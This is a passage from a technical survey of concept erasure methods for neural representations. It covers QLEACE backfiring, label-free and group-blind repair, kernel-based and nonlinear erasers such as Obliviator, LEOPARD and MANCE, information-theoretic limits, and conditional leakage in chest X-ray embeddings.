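QLEACE made the classes much harder for MLPs to learn but easier for ConvNeXt V2, whose description length fell to a third of its value on unedited images. The MLPs' result was the same in every run to two decimal places, which may mean that they learned nothing. Someone who tested QLEACE only with MLPs would have concluded that it worked better than LEACE.

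The length of training also mattered. At first, ConvNeXt and Swin networks learned more slowly from QLEACE images than from images edited in any other way. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped suddenly and ended up lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Swin's description length was still higher than on unedited images because it includes the long period of slow learning. Backfiring also occurred in all the two- and three-layer MLPs trained on CIFARNet, so it doesn't require a sophisticated network.

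LEACE raised the average description length in every row of the table, though for ConvNeXt the increase was within the variation between runs. Quirke and Belrose found that LEACE consistently slowed learning across their experiments, and that networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not seem to overcome it any better. In principle, LEACE cannot lower the best loss that an MLP can reach, because LEACE is affine and an MLP could apply the same edit in its first layer.

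Quirke and Belrose explain backfiring by the limited range of pixel values, which all lie between 0 and 255. All images therefore lie inside a cube with one dimension per pixel value. QLEACE stretches, rotates and shifts this cube differently for each class, so each class gets its own slanted box. A network can then learn to classify an image by which box it fits into. The black-and-white pixel is the simplest case, since its only two values are the ends of the range, and QLEACE moves them to different places for the two classes. The explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it separately from other traces of the label that might remain.

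To avoid the problem, Quirke and Belrose designed a label-free approximation called ALF-QLEACE. It works as follows:

1. Apply LEACE, so that all classes have the same mean.
2. Compare each class's covariance matrix with the average over classes, and find the direction in which any class differs most.
3. Project that direction out of every image, recompute the covariances and repeat.

The method cannot add information because it applies the same transformation to every image. But it leaves some covariance differences in place, and each round removes a whole direction. In the example of two normal distributions with different spreads, LEACE removes x1 and the first round of projection removes x2, which leaves nothing. Total repair keeps the variation in both x1 and x2.

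ALF-QLEACE often slowed learning less than LEACE alone, even though it begins with LEACE. For ConvNeXt in the table, it made the classes slightly easier to learn than they were from unedited images. The data-processing inequality allows this because it limits how much information is present, not how quickly a network learns to use it. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing the directions with the most variance helps training by partly normalizing the data. They tested this by normalizing the images beforehand, but the results were ambiguous.

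They also used gradient-based optimization to edit the images directly until the classes had nearly equal means and covariances, with a penalty for moving too far from the originals. This method uses the labels, so the inequality doesn't rule out a leak, but they saw no backfiring. It also edits only a fixed set of images and gives no function to apply to new ones. They conclude that all their quadratic methods backfire, but their detailed results show a large effect only for QLEACE.

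### When the label is a guess

Label-dependent maps also need a label for every new input. When a user sends a language model a request, nobody has labeled it harmful or harmless. To apply total repair, the developer would have to guess the label and use the map for the guessed class.

Suppose the guess is wrong with probability e, and within each class the errors are independent of the representation. Let ν be the common target distribution, and let α₀ and α₁ be the distributions that result when inputs without and with the concept go through the wrong map. After repair, the two classes have the distributions

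(1 − e)ν + eα₀ and (1 − e)ν + eα₁.

The ν terms cancel when we subtract one distribution from the other, so the total variation distance is e times the distance between α₀ and α₁, which is at most e. With a 5 percent error rate, no classifier can exceed 52.5 percent balanced accuracy. As with random repair, this is an average, and the few inputs that go through the wrong map may be easy to identify.

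Errors of this kind could come from random mistakes in a database. But when the label is guessed from the representation, the errors are concentrated among inputs that look like members of the other class, so the bound e can fail.

For example, suppose the representation is a number spread evenly over [0, 10] when the concept is absent and over [9, 19] when it is present, and the two groups are equally large. The best guess is "absent" below 9.5 and "present" above it, which is wrong for 5 percent of each group. The correct maps shift each group by 4.5 toward the other, so that both fill [4.5, 14.5].

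With guessed labels, the eraser shifts inputs without the concept between 9.5 and 10 the wrong way, and they land between 5 and 5.5. Their group is twice as dense there as elsewhere and has no inputs above 14. The other group has no inputs below 5 and is twice as dense between 13.5 and 14. The total variation distance between the groups is 0.10, twice the error rate of the guesses, so a classifier can reach at most 55 percent balanced accuracy.

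A weaker bound holds no matter what the errors depend on. If the guess is wrong for a fraction e₀ of inputs without the concept and a fraction e₁ of inputs with it, the first group's distribution is within e₀ of the target and the second group's is within e₁. The two distributions are therefore at most e₀ + e₁ apart, and in this example they are exactly that far apart.

If the guess is the best one possible from the representation alone, the identity for balanced error gives e₀ + e₁ = 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance before repair. The whole procedure is also a single function of the representation, so it cannot increase that distance. The distance after repair is therefore at most the smaller of TV and 1 − TV. Guessing works well if the concept was almost perfectly detectable before repair, but the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement if TV was 0.5 or less.

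In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020), Wang, Guo and colleagues analyze enforcing fairness between groups defined by unreliable labels. They prove that if the errors don't change a group's size, the true group and its mislabeled version differ in total variation by at most the share of true members with the wrong label. So if a repair makes the mislabeled groups match exactly, the true groups are again at most e₀ + e₁ apart. A developer can estimate these error rates from a separate dataset with only the true and unreliable labels.

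### Repair without labels

Langbridge and colleagues say that repairing unlabeled data is a priority for future work. The method in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (Zhou and Mareček, 2023) does not use individual labels. It applies one map to everyone and needs only the distribution of the attributes in each group, which might come from a census. It assumes that the data to be repaired are an unbiased sample of the same population.

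Their map can split an input into weighted copies, but it splits inputs with the same value in the same way, whatever their group. For each value i, let V_i be the share of the first group with that value minus the share of the second, divided by the share of the whole population. Let γ_ij be the mass that the plan moves from value i to value j. The groups have the same distribution after repair exactly when, for every destination j,

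Σ_i γ_ij V_i = 0.

Every destination must receive a balanced mixture of values typical of one group and typical of the other. Zhou and Mareček also allow partial repair, in which the sum for each destination j may differ from zero by up to Θ_j. The total variation distance is then at most half the sum of these tolerances.

Total repair without labels is always possible, because one can replace every value with a random draw from the target distribution. But this destroys all the information in the attribute, and sometimes no repair without labels can do better. In the pixel example, V is 0.4 for black and −0.4 for white, so every destination must receive equal amounts of black and white, which makes it impossible to infer the original color from the result. Repair with labels, by contrast, leaves 80 percent of the pixels unchanged.

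Zhou and Mareček's method represents the data on a grid of possible values. Repairing several attributes jointly requires a grid that covers their combinations, which isn't feasible for a representation with hundreds of coordinates. In their experiments, they also computed the group distributions from the same dataset they repaired, so the results don't show how the method performs when population figures are slightly wrong.

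*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) studies how to repair a prediction, rather than a representation, without labels. For two groups, it works out the most accurate prediction that is independent of group membership and doesn't use the group label. Like the best repair with labels, this prediction solves a barycenter problem, but with a different transport cost and no explicit formula.

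The solution depends on an input x only through two numbers: the best unrestricted prediction, and

Δ(x) ∝ P(group 1 | x)/p₁ − P(group 2 | x)/p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. Δ measures how strongly x points to one group or the other. When it is zero, the prediction doesn't change. The optimal predictor therefore relies on an estimate of the label even though it never receives the label itself. As Divol and Gaucher point out, a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome can then affect someone's prediction simply because it is informative about their group.

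This can also change how people rank within their group. The quantile recipe preserves that ranking when the groups are known. Divol and Gaucher prove that no fair prediction made without labels can preserve it if the original predictions were unfair and x never fully determines someone's group.

*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) provides a practical algorithm for the same setting. The algorithm combines an existing prediction with an explicit predictor of the group and needs only unlabeled data to fit the correction. Its finite-sample guarantees depend on both estimates being accurate.

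The nonlinear eraser of Simai and colleagues uses labels during training but not when it erases. An encoder turns the representation x into an erased version z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the concept label. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and any dependence between z and the label. Because the decoder can get the concept from the label, the encoder can leave it out of z. The trained encoder takes only x as input, so it cannot add information about the concept.

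Simai and colleagues' proof that an ideal encoder loses nothing except the concept rests on two assumptions. The rest of the content must be independent of the concept, and each representation must correspond to exactly one combination of content and concept. The second assumption means that x determines the label, so the encoder can infer the label without being given it. The black-and-white pixel violates this assumption, since either color can occur with or without the concept. The only erased version of the pixel that is independent of the concept is a constant, and no decoder can recover the color from a constant, even if it is given the label.

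## How much of the concept do nonlinear predictors recover in experiments?

In 2022, a neural network could still recover gender from word vectors with 97 percent accuracy after one of the first nonlinear erasers had edited them. With the newest erasers, the probes that researchers have tried perform close to chance. These erasers learn an edit that makes the groups hard to tell apart, rather than computing a transport map. They need concept labels only while fitting the edit, so the edit can't add information about the concept to new inputs. But they make the edited representations only approximately independent of the concept, and researchers mostly judge the result by training probes, which can fail even when the concept is still there.

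### Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space

A kernel is a similarity function k(x, y) that equals the dot product of two longer vectors, φ(x) and φ(y), whose entries are called features. For a quadratic kernel, the features include squares and pairwise products of the coordinates. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), has infinitely many features. A linear predictor on the features is a nonlinear predictor on the original vector, and a computer can use the kernel to train one without computing the features themselves.

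Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, used kernels to turn a linear eraser into a nonlinear one:

1. Convert each vector into 1,024 numbers that approximate its features.
2. Train a projection that removes one direction from the features, against a linear classifier that tries to predict the concept from what remains.
3. Train a neural network to turn each original vector into a new one of the same size, whose features match the projected features.

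They applied this to GloVe word vectors labeled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, classifiers with any of the kernels predicted the label with over 99 percent accuracy. Afterward, a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged 49 percent accuracy with a sigmoid kernel, 59 percent with polynomial kernels, 69 percent with Gaussian kernels and 75 percent with Laplace kernels. But a neural network with a single hidden layer reached 97 percent whichever kernel the eraser had used. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, even a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98 percent.

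Ravfogel and colleagues explain that each kernel, and each setting of a kernel, defines different features, so removing the direction that separates the groups in one set of features doesn't stop a predictor from separating them with another. Akbari and colleagues add that the projection protects only against predictors that are linear in the features. It therefore has the same limitation in these longer vectors that LEACE has in the original ones.

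The Gaussian kernel does not avoid this problem. Two groups of vectors have the same average Gaussian features only if their distributions are identical, but this applies to features computed from actual vectors. After the eraser projects a feature vector, usually no vector of the original size has exactly those features, so the network in step 3 can only approximate them.

A common test of bias would not have revealed that the neural network could still recover gender after erasure. The test measures whether male names are closer than female names to words for scientific fields rather than artistic ones. Erasure with every kernel, including the linear one, cut this association by about half, from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75.

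### Making the edited vectors match

Later methods apply the Gaussian-kernel condition to the edited vectors themselves. One way to measure the remaining difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which is the distance between the groups' average features:

MMD² = ‖E[φ(X) | Z = 1] − E[φ(X) | Z = 0]‖².

Another is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, the squared size of the covariance between features of the representation and features of the concept label. For a binary concept, if the label itself is its only feature, the identity that links covariance to the difference in averages gives

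HSIC = p²(1 − p)² · MMD²,

where p is the share of inputs with the concept. Minimizing either quantity then has the same goal. In effect, these methods impose LEACE's condition of equal averages on an infinite list of features, and meeting it exactly would give independence.

A small value is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, one group takes the values 1 and −1 and the other takes 0, √2 and −√2, so the groups share no values. But MMD² is only 0.036 for a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. With σ = 3, it is about 0.00002, which sampling noise would hide in a dataset of a few thousand examples.

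### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, reduces HSIC over many rounds. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a small neural network whose output has low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with the original vectors. If labels for a task worth preserving are available, such as professions, the network also keeps HSIC with those labels high.
2. Among functions of this output that are uncorrelated with the concept, find those most strongly related to the original vectors and the task. Their values become the input to the next round.

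Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies, where the concept is gender, and on two sets of tweets. For the tweets, the concept is whether the text is in African-American English or Standard American English, which the datasets use as a label for race. After each round, they trained three neural networks and seven Gaussian-kernel classifiers to predict the concept, and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator brought this accuracy close to the share of the most common class on every dataset. In their two main comparisons on BERT, the best earlier eraser left it 8 to 14 percentage points higher.

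They also measured accuracy on the task after each round, so they could track how erasure affected it. Much of the time goes into removing the last traces of the concept. For BERT's biography vectors, without profession labels, reducing gender prediction accuracy from 99.4 to 70 percent took 22 seconds. Going from 60 percent to chance took 324 seconds, two thirds of the total.

Erasure also lowers task accuracy more when the concept and the task are more strongly correlated. Akbari and colleagues varied the mix of dialects among happy and sad tweets, then continued erasure until race could be predicted with only 55 percent accuracy. When each class had equal shares of both dialects, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4 to 74.5 percent. When one dialect made up 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4 to 57.8 percent.

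Some models' representations were easier to edit than others. When profession labels guided the edit, removing gender from the vectors of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model reduced profession accuracy only mildly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how information is arranged in a particular model. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, however, because predictions that are independent of gender must assign each profession equally often to women and men, and the real shares differ.

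HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent, but training isn't guaranteed to reduce it to zero. Akbari and colleagues say that finding a closed-form method that guarantees optimal nonlinear erasure is an open problem.

### Finding a projection that hides the concept

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use a much simpler edit called LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that minimizes MMD between the groups. The user chooses the projection's rank, the number of dimensions it keeps. LEOPARD averages MMD over five Gaussian kernels of different widths (up to a constant factor), so it is less likely to miss a difference that one width detects poorly.

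In the four-cluster example, both groups take the values 1 and −1 equally often on the first coordinate. LEOPARD could therefore erase the concept completely with a rank-one projection that keeps only that coordinate, whereas LEACE would change nothing. But in the example of two normal distributions with different spreads, the groups differ in mean or variance along every direction, so a projection can hide the concept only by removing everything.

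LEOPARD alone had trouble removing strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger added a version that first applies a LEACE projection. They compared both versions with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier erasers that train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each group. The table shows their results for the biographies, whose BERT vectors have 768 dimensions.

| Edit | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
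|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, rank 10 | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, rank 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, rank 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Most common class | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Keeping 150 dimensions instead of 50 preserved much more information about profession and raised the gender probe's accuracy by less than 2 points. LEACE followed by LEOPARD worked less well on tweets. With 15 dimensions left, accuracy was 57.2 percent for race and 70.2 percent for sentiment, compared with 53.7 and 73.9 percent for FaRM and KRaM. LEACE followed by LEOPARD therefore removed less information about race and preserved less about sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear projections when a model represents a concept nonlinearly.

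The ranking also depends on the measure. FaRM hid gender in the biographies better than any version of LEOPARD in the table when measured by description length, which reflects how much data a probe needs to learn the concept. But it did worse than LEACE followed by LEOPARD when measured by probe accuracy.

### Keeping edits close to natural data

All these methods apply a general rule to every vector. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, instead adapt each edit to the vector's surroundings. They assume that the vectors a model produces from natural inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that moving along this surface does less damage to other concepts than leaving it. One round of MANCE works as follows:

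1. Find the unedited vectors nearest to the current one, and use the main directions in which they vary as a local approximation of the surface.
2. Take a neural probe trained to predict the concept, and compute the direction in which a small move would change its output most. Keep only the part of this direction that lies along the surface.
3. Remove some of the vector's component along the result, but move it by no more than a tenth of its average distance to those neighbors.

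MANCE repeats this 60 times and trains a new probe every eighth round, since removing one signal can expose another. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and projects out the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings, 80 of which involve attributes of faces in photographs. The other 39 combine 13 language models with three concepts: gender in the biographies, sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and whether a response is safe. They measured damage by training probes for a second concept in each setting: profession for gender, answer preference for sycophancy, and helpfulness for safety. The table gives the average accuracy of a neural probe for the erased concept across the 13 models. The MANCE++ figures come from edits that lowered accuracy on the second concept by at most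 5 points.

| Concept | Most common class | LEACE | LEACE and covariance projection | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |

For sycophancy, differences in averages and covariances accounted for almost everything the probe could use. For gender and safety, the probe also found other differences, which only the nonlinear rounds removed. Obliviator left the probe an average of 4.0 points above chance under the same 5-point limit and did not bring the gender probe to chance in any of the 13 models. This doesn't contradict Akbari and colleagues' results, because they let task accuracy fall as far as full erasure required and had far more biographies to train on.

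Avitan and colleagues credit the surface constraint for the improvement. Without it, MANCE++ left 6 to 10 points of leakage. But the version without the constraint also used a single step size for all vectors instead of limiting each vector's movement individually, so that change could explain part of the difference.

Two features of the evaluation make the near-perfect results less certain. First, MANCE produces a new set of vectors in each round, and of the rounds within the damage limit, Avitan and colleagues report the one in which the probe came closest to chance. They choose this round using the same test examples on which they report the result, which makes leakage look smaller than it would on fresh data. Second, they count a result as chance if it is within half a point, which is less than the standard error of about one point for a probe's accuracy on 2,400 test examples.

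For safety, accuracy on helpfulness stayed the same to a tenth of a point in 10 of the 13 models. The edit may have done no damage, or the helpfulness probe may have been no better than a constant guess even before the edit, leaving no accuracy above that level to lose. Avitan and colleagues say that their figures come from a fixed type of probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

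### How much information can survive perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) approaches the problem from the other end. It assumes that the edited representation is exactly independent of the concept and derives how much other information can remain. Let R be the edited representation, and let the edit use only the original representation X, possibly with some randomness. The information that R contains about X then satisfies

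I(R; X) ≤ H(X | Z),

where H(X | Z) is the average number of bits needed to specify X for someone who already knows the concept label.

The proof begins with an identity for mutual information:

I(R; X) + I(R; Z | X) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X | Z).

Since the edit uses only X, R contains no information about the concept that X doesn't, so the second term on the left is zero. Under perfect erasure, I(R; Z) is also zero. This leaves I(R; X) = I(R; X | Z), which can't exceed H(X | Z). By the same identity, if erasure is imperfect, R must reveal at least one bit about the concept for every bit of information about X that it keeps beyond H(X | Z).

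For example, suppose there are four equally common vectors, two with the concept and two without it. Identifying one takes 2 bits, or 1 bit if the label is known. An edit can pair each vector that has the concept with a different one that lacks it and map both to the same output. Both groups then produce the same two outputs equally often. The edit keeps 1 bit, the most possible if the concept is fully removed, and loses only the bit that indicated whether the concept was present.

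*Fundamental Limits* constructs edits that reach the maximum under two conditions. Each vector must occur in only one group, so that the vector determines the label. The groups must also have the same list of probabilities, though the probabilities can belong to different vectors. The edit then maps each group one-to-one onto the same set of outputs, so anyone who knows the label can undo it.

If the probabilities differ, perfect erasure is still possible, but the edit has to send some vectors to randomly chosen outputs. Suppose the two vectors in one group have probabilities of ½ each, while those in the other have ¾ and ¼. If the common outputs have probabilities of ½ each, the edit must split the vector with probability ¾ between them. It then keeps about 0.66 bits of information, compared with an upper limit of 0.91. Finding the best split is computationally hard in general, so *Fundamental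 Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses an approximate algorithm that comes within 0.53 bits of the best.

The black-and-white pixel, which violates the first condition, shows why that condition matters. The upper limit on the information kept is 0.97 bits, but the only edit that removes the concept perfectly without using labels is to replace the pixel with a constant, which keeps no information. According to *Fundamental Limits*, some information can survive whenever there are more possible representations than concept values, but the pixel has only two of each.

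The theory also assumes a finite set of possible representations with known probabilities. This is reasonable for a fixed list of word vectors, but a language model can produce a new vector for almost every text. In a sample where each vector occurs once and the groups are equally large, the theorem allows any random pairing between groups. The result is independent of the concept on that sample, but the pairing doesn't extend to new vectors, and neither does a transport plan between two samples.

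A random pairing keeps the maximum number of bits, but it may also make the vectors useless in practice, because vectors with similar meanings can end up far apart and a later layer could not use them. Optimal transport reduces this risk by moving vectors as little as possible.

*Fundamental Limits* also tests the method on real embeddings, including 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embeddings of online comments, from which it removes information about religion. The method hid the concept better than the other erasers in the comparison. However, the probabilities had to be estimated from a sample, so the proof of perfect erasure applies to the estimated distribution, not the real one.

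### What a failed probe shows

If a probe reaches 70 percent balanced accuracy on new data, the total variation distance between the groups is at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. A probe at chance gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for any two distributions.

Akbari and colleagues trained a simplified version of their eraser, with one deeper network and no repeated rounds, and then probed the result for gender. Neural networks predicted gender no better than chance, but a Gaussian-kernel classifier reached about 80 percent accuracy. When they compressed the vectors into fewer dimensions and trained the neural networks again, the networks did about as well as the kernel classifier. The eraser had left gender information in the vectors, and the first networks missed it only because they were hard to train on the uncompressed vectors.

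The result concerns the simplified eraser, not the finished Obliviator, which was tested with both types of probe. But it affects how to interpret other experiments that use only one type. In most of the language-model settings, the neural probe's accuracy after MANCE++ almost exactly equals the share of the most common class. A probe that predicts the most common class for every input has that accuracy, and it may do so because the concept is gone or because its training failed.

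Akbari and colleagues also measured the probe's accuracy on its own training data. They argue that if a large network can't memorize which training vectors have the concept, the vectors with and without it probably overlap. This supports their conclusion, but a network could also fail to memorize its training data because it is hard to train.

LEOPARD's results show a sign of leakage that the gender probe barely detected. After LEACE and LEOPARD at rank 50, the probe was right 54.1 percent of the time, only 0.6 points more often than a constant guess. Saillenfest and Lemberger also trained a profession classifier on the same vectors and compared how often it predicted each profession for women and for men. The absolute differences added up to 0.29, so the total variation distance between the two sets of predictions is half that, 0.145. Someone who saw only the predicted profession could therefore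 guess gender with a balanced accuracy of about 57 percent. The classifier used only the edited vectors, so they must reveal at least this much about gender.

Akbari and colleagues report that after Obliviator erased gender from BERT's biography vectors, the average difference between women and men was 0.0147 per profession. Over 28 professions this adds up to 0.41, which by a similar calculation would allow a balanced accuracy of about 60 percent in predicting gender. Either they measured the difference before erasure was complete, or their probes missed some of the remaining gender information.

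### Bounds that cover every predictor

Unlike a probe, which gives a lower limit, a certificate gives an upper limit on the total variation distance, and therefore on the accuracy of every predictor, including ones nobody has trained. Total repair and the edits in *Fundamental Limits* give a limit of zero when the distributions are known exactly. Getting a certificate from a sample requires an edited representation whose form makes the distance measurable.

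One option is to replace every vector with one of k codes. A researcher can then count how often each code occurs among n new examples from each group and compute the total variation distance between the observed frequencies. With 99 percent confidence, the true distance is at most

observed distance + √(k/n) + √(4.6/n).

The second term covers the expected error in estimating the frequencies, and the third allows for an unrepresentative sample. With 20 codes, 10,000 new examples per group and an observed distance of 0.03, the true distance is at most 0.10, so no predictor that receives only the code can have a balanced accuracy above 55 percent. However, each code can carry at most 4.3 bits of information. This may be enough for a simple decision, but the later layers of a language model could not continue their computation from it.

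Another option keeps full vectors but requires a formula for their density in each group, p₀ without the concept and p₁ with it. The total variation distance is then the average of

max(0, 1 − p₁(R)/p₀(R))

over inputs without the concept. This quantity always lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 examples are enough to estimate its average to within about 0.02, whatever the number of dimensions. If the edit is an invertible map for each group, the densities after the edit follow from those before it. But someone still has to supply the original densities, and for a language model's representations these come from another fitted model. If that model is wrong, the limit can be wrong too, and a predictor may recover more of the concept than the certificate allows.

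## Can the concept be recovered by combining the erased representation with other information?

The concept can often be recovered this way, because erasure guarantees apply to someone who has only the edited representation. Even a representation that is fully independent of the concept can reveal it to someone who knows something else about the input. Some leakage of this kind is unavoidable if the concept is associated with the task the representation serves. Inside a network, the other information can come from unedited tokens or from a path that bypasses the edit.

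### Two bits that reveal a third

An edited representation that is independent of a concept can still reveal it when combined with another variable, even if that variable is also independent of the concept. He et al. show this with two independent fair coin flips, W and Z, recorded as 0 or 1. Z is the concept, and the edited representation is W XOR Z, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The representation is 1 half of the time whatever Z is, so it is independent of Z. W alone is also independent of Z, but someone who has both W and the representation can work out Z with certainty.

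The same situation arises after total repair of the four clusters, where the concept is present when the two coordinates have the same sign. Repair can keep the first coordinate and set the second to zero. The result is independent of the concept, but anyone who learns the sign of the original second coordinate can compare it with the sign of the first and recover the concept every time.

An erased representation that keeps as much other information as possible can still reveal the concept when combined with outside information. Suppose the original representation is the pair (W, Z), where Z is the concept. Under the definition of perfect nonlinear guardedness that Simai and colleagues use, both W and W XOR Z are ideal erased versions. Each is independent of Z, keeps one bit, and allows someone who knows Z to reconstruct the pair. But a recipient who already knows W can recover Z from W XOR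 Z, while receiving W would tell them nothing new about Z.

### Leakage among inputs with the same task label

In He and colleagues' chest X-ray example, a hospital shares vectors for diagnosing a collapsed lung (W) but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube (Z). The diagnosis is evidence about the tube, and He and colleagues use "imputation" to mean inferring the tube from the diagnosis alone. Conditional leakage is the additional information the vectors contain about the tube when the diagnosis is already known.

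They prove that a representation can't be independent of Z, informative about W and free of conditional leakage if W and Z are associated. To see why, suppose a representation R has no conditional leakage. For any set A of representations, let h₁ be the probability that R falls in A for a patient with a collapsed lung, and h₀ the probability for a patient without one. By assumption, the tube doesn't affect these probabilities. Let π₁ be the share of collapsed lungs among images with a tube, and π₀ the share among images without one. Then

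P(R in A | Z = 1) − P(R in A | Z = 0) = (π₁ − π₀)(h₁ − h₀).

If R is also independent of the tube, the left side is zero. Since π₁ and π₀ differ, h₁ must equal h₀ for every set A. R then has the same distribution with and without a collapsed lung, so it is useless for diagnosis.

In the hospital's data, about 88 percent of images with a tube show a collapsed lung (π₁), compared with about 11 percent of those without (π₀). Suppose R is a yes-or-no score that is "yes" for 90 percent of images of collapsed lungs and 10 percent of other images, whether or not there is a tube. R is then "yes" for 80 percent of images with a tube and 19 percent of those without. Equalizing these rates while keeping the score useful requires treating images with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether there is a tube.

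The theorem covers total repair and every nonlinear eraser designed to make the representation independent of the concept. Their guarantee still holds for someone who sees only R, who can't predict the concept better than a constant guess would. But a recipient who needs R for diagnosis will often have some diagnoses too, and the guarantee doesn't cover R combined with them.

### The linear version

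LEACE faces the same conflict, with averages in place of distributions. The law of total covariance splits the covariance between representation and concept into a part within the task groups and a part between them:

Cov(R, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of inputs with W = 1. Within task group w, c_w is the covariance between representation and concept, ρ_w is the share of inputs with the concept, and μ_w is the average representation. The last term appears because the task groups differ both in their average representation and in how common the concept is.

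LEACE makes the whole sum zero. If W and Z are associated and the task groups still have different averages, the last term isn't zero, so at least one of c₀ and c₁ must be nonzero to cancel it. A linear probe trained within the task group whose c is nonzero can then detect the concept. The only way to avoid this is to give both task groups the same average, which removes the linear signal for the task.

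Even if W and Z are unrelated, LEACE can leave linear leakage within the task groups, because it removes only one direction for a binary concept, while c₀ and c₁ can point in different directions. Suppose the groups are equally large, c₀ = (1, 1) and c₁ = (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), so LEACE removes that direction. The second coordinate remains, and it tends to be higher when the concept is present in one group and lower when it is present in the other. Linear probes trained on each group separately can therefore detect the concept, even though a linear probe trained on both groups together cannot.

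### SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE

Linear guardedness determines the direction in which an edit must move points, but not where they land. LEACE uses this freedom to make the edit as small as possible. SPLINCE, introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), uses it to keep the covariance between the representation and the task label exactly the same while still achieving linear guardedness. This is possible whenever that covariance doesn't point along the mean difference δ.

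The conflict also applies to SPLINCE, because the covariance it preserves equals q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀), the factor that keeps the last term above from being zero. So whenever the task and concept are associated and the task had a linear signal before erasure, SPLINCE must leave linear leakage within the task groups. SPLINCE also removes the same direction as LEACE, so a linear model retrained on its output has access to the same information as one retrained on LEACE's output. In the X-ray experiments, the AUROC (a measure of ranking quality where chance is 0.5) of retrained linear models differed by at most 0.009 between the two erasers.

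He et al. instead aim to make both c₀ and c₁ zero, and their task-conditional LEACE is the smallest affine edit that does this. It removes at most two directions. After the edit, no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess within each task group under a convex loss. Fitting the edit requires data with both concept and task labels, but the same map can then be applied to every new vector without knowing either label.

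The price is global linear guardedness. With c₀ and c₁ equal to zero, the formula leaves

Cov(R, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) · Cov(R, W).

The edit leaves the covariance between the vectors and the tube that would remain if the vectors revealed nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis. A linear probe can therefore still infer the tube from the diagnosis. This suits a hospital that shares the vectors with people who are allowed to learn the diagnosis, but it is a poor choice if any inference about the tube is unacceptable. The edit also guarantees nothing against nonlinear predictors.

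### Chest X-rays and photographs of faces

He and colleagues tested these predictions on 19,237 chest X-rays, using vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on such images. They fitted each eraser on one group of patients, trained logistic regressions and neural networks to detect the tube in a second group, and measured AUROC on a third. For the tube, "any predictor" in the table means whichever of the two types of model did better on validation data.

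| What the predictor detects | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among all images (any predictor) | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis (any predictor) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis (logistic regression) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung (linear model) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung (neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

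After LEACE, the vectors still add information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, since they predict it with an AUROC of 0.771 within each diagnosis. A hospital might miss this if it compared only the AUROC of the diagnosis alone (0.886) with that of the best predictor without the diagnosis (0.804).

Most of that leakage is nonlinear, and neither eraser is guaranteed to prevent it. The linear part, 0.606, comes from both the conflict described above and ordinary error from applying an eraser to new patients. To separate these causes, He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the vectors to be released. Logistic regression then reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE. The covariance formula predicts the leakage that LEACE leaves in this setting.

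LEACE also made the vectors much less useful to linear models. To give images with and without a tube the same average score, a linear model has to score collapsed lungs lower when a tube is present. Before the edit, the model separated collapsed lungs from healthy images better when the collapsed lungs had a tube. Afterward it did much worse on the ones with a tube, with an AUROC of about 0.61 compared with 0.81. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the total loss. But only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so He and colleagues had little data for estimating c₀. Among images without a collapsed lung, logistic regression detected the tube slightly better after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE.

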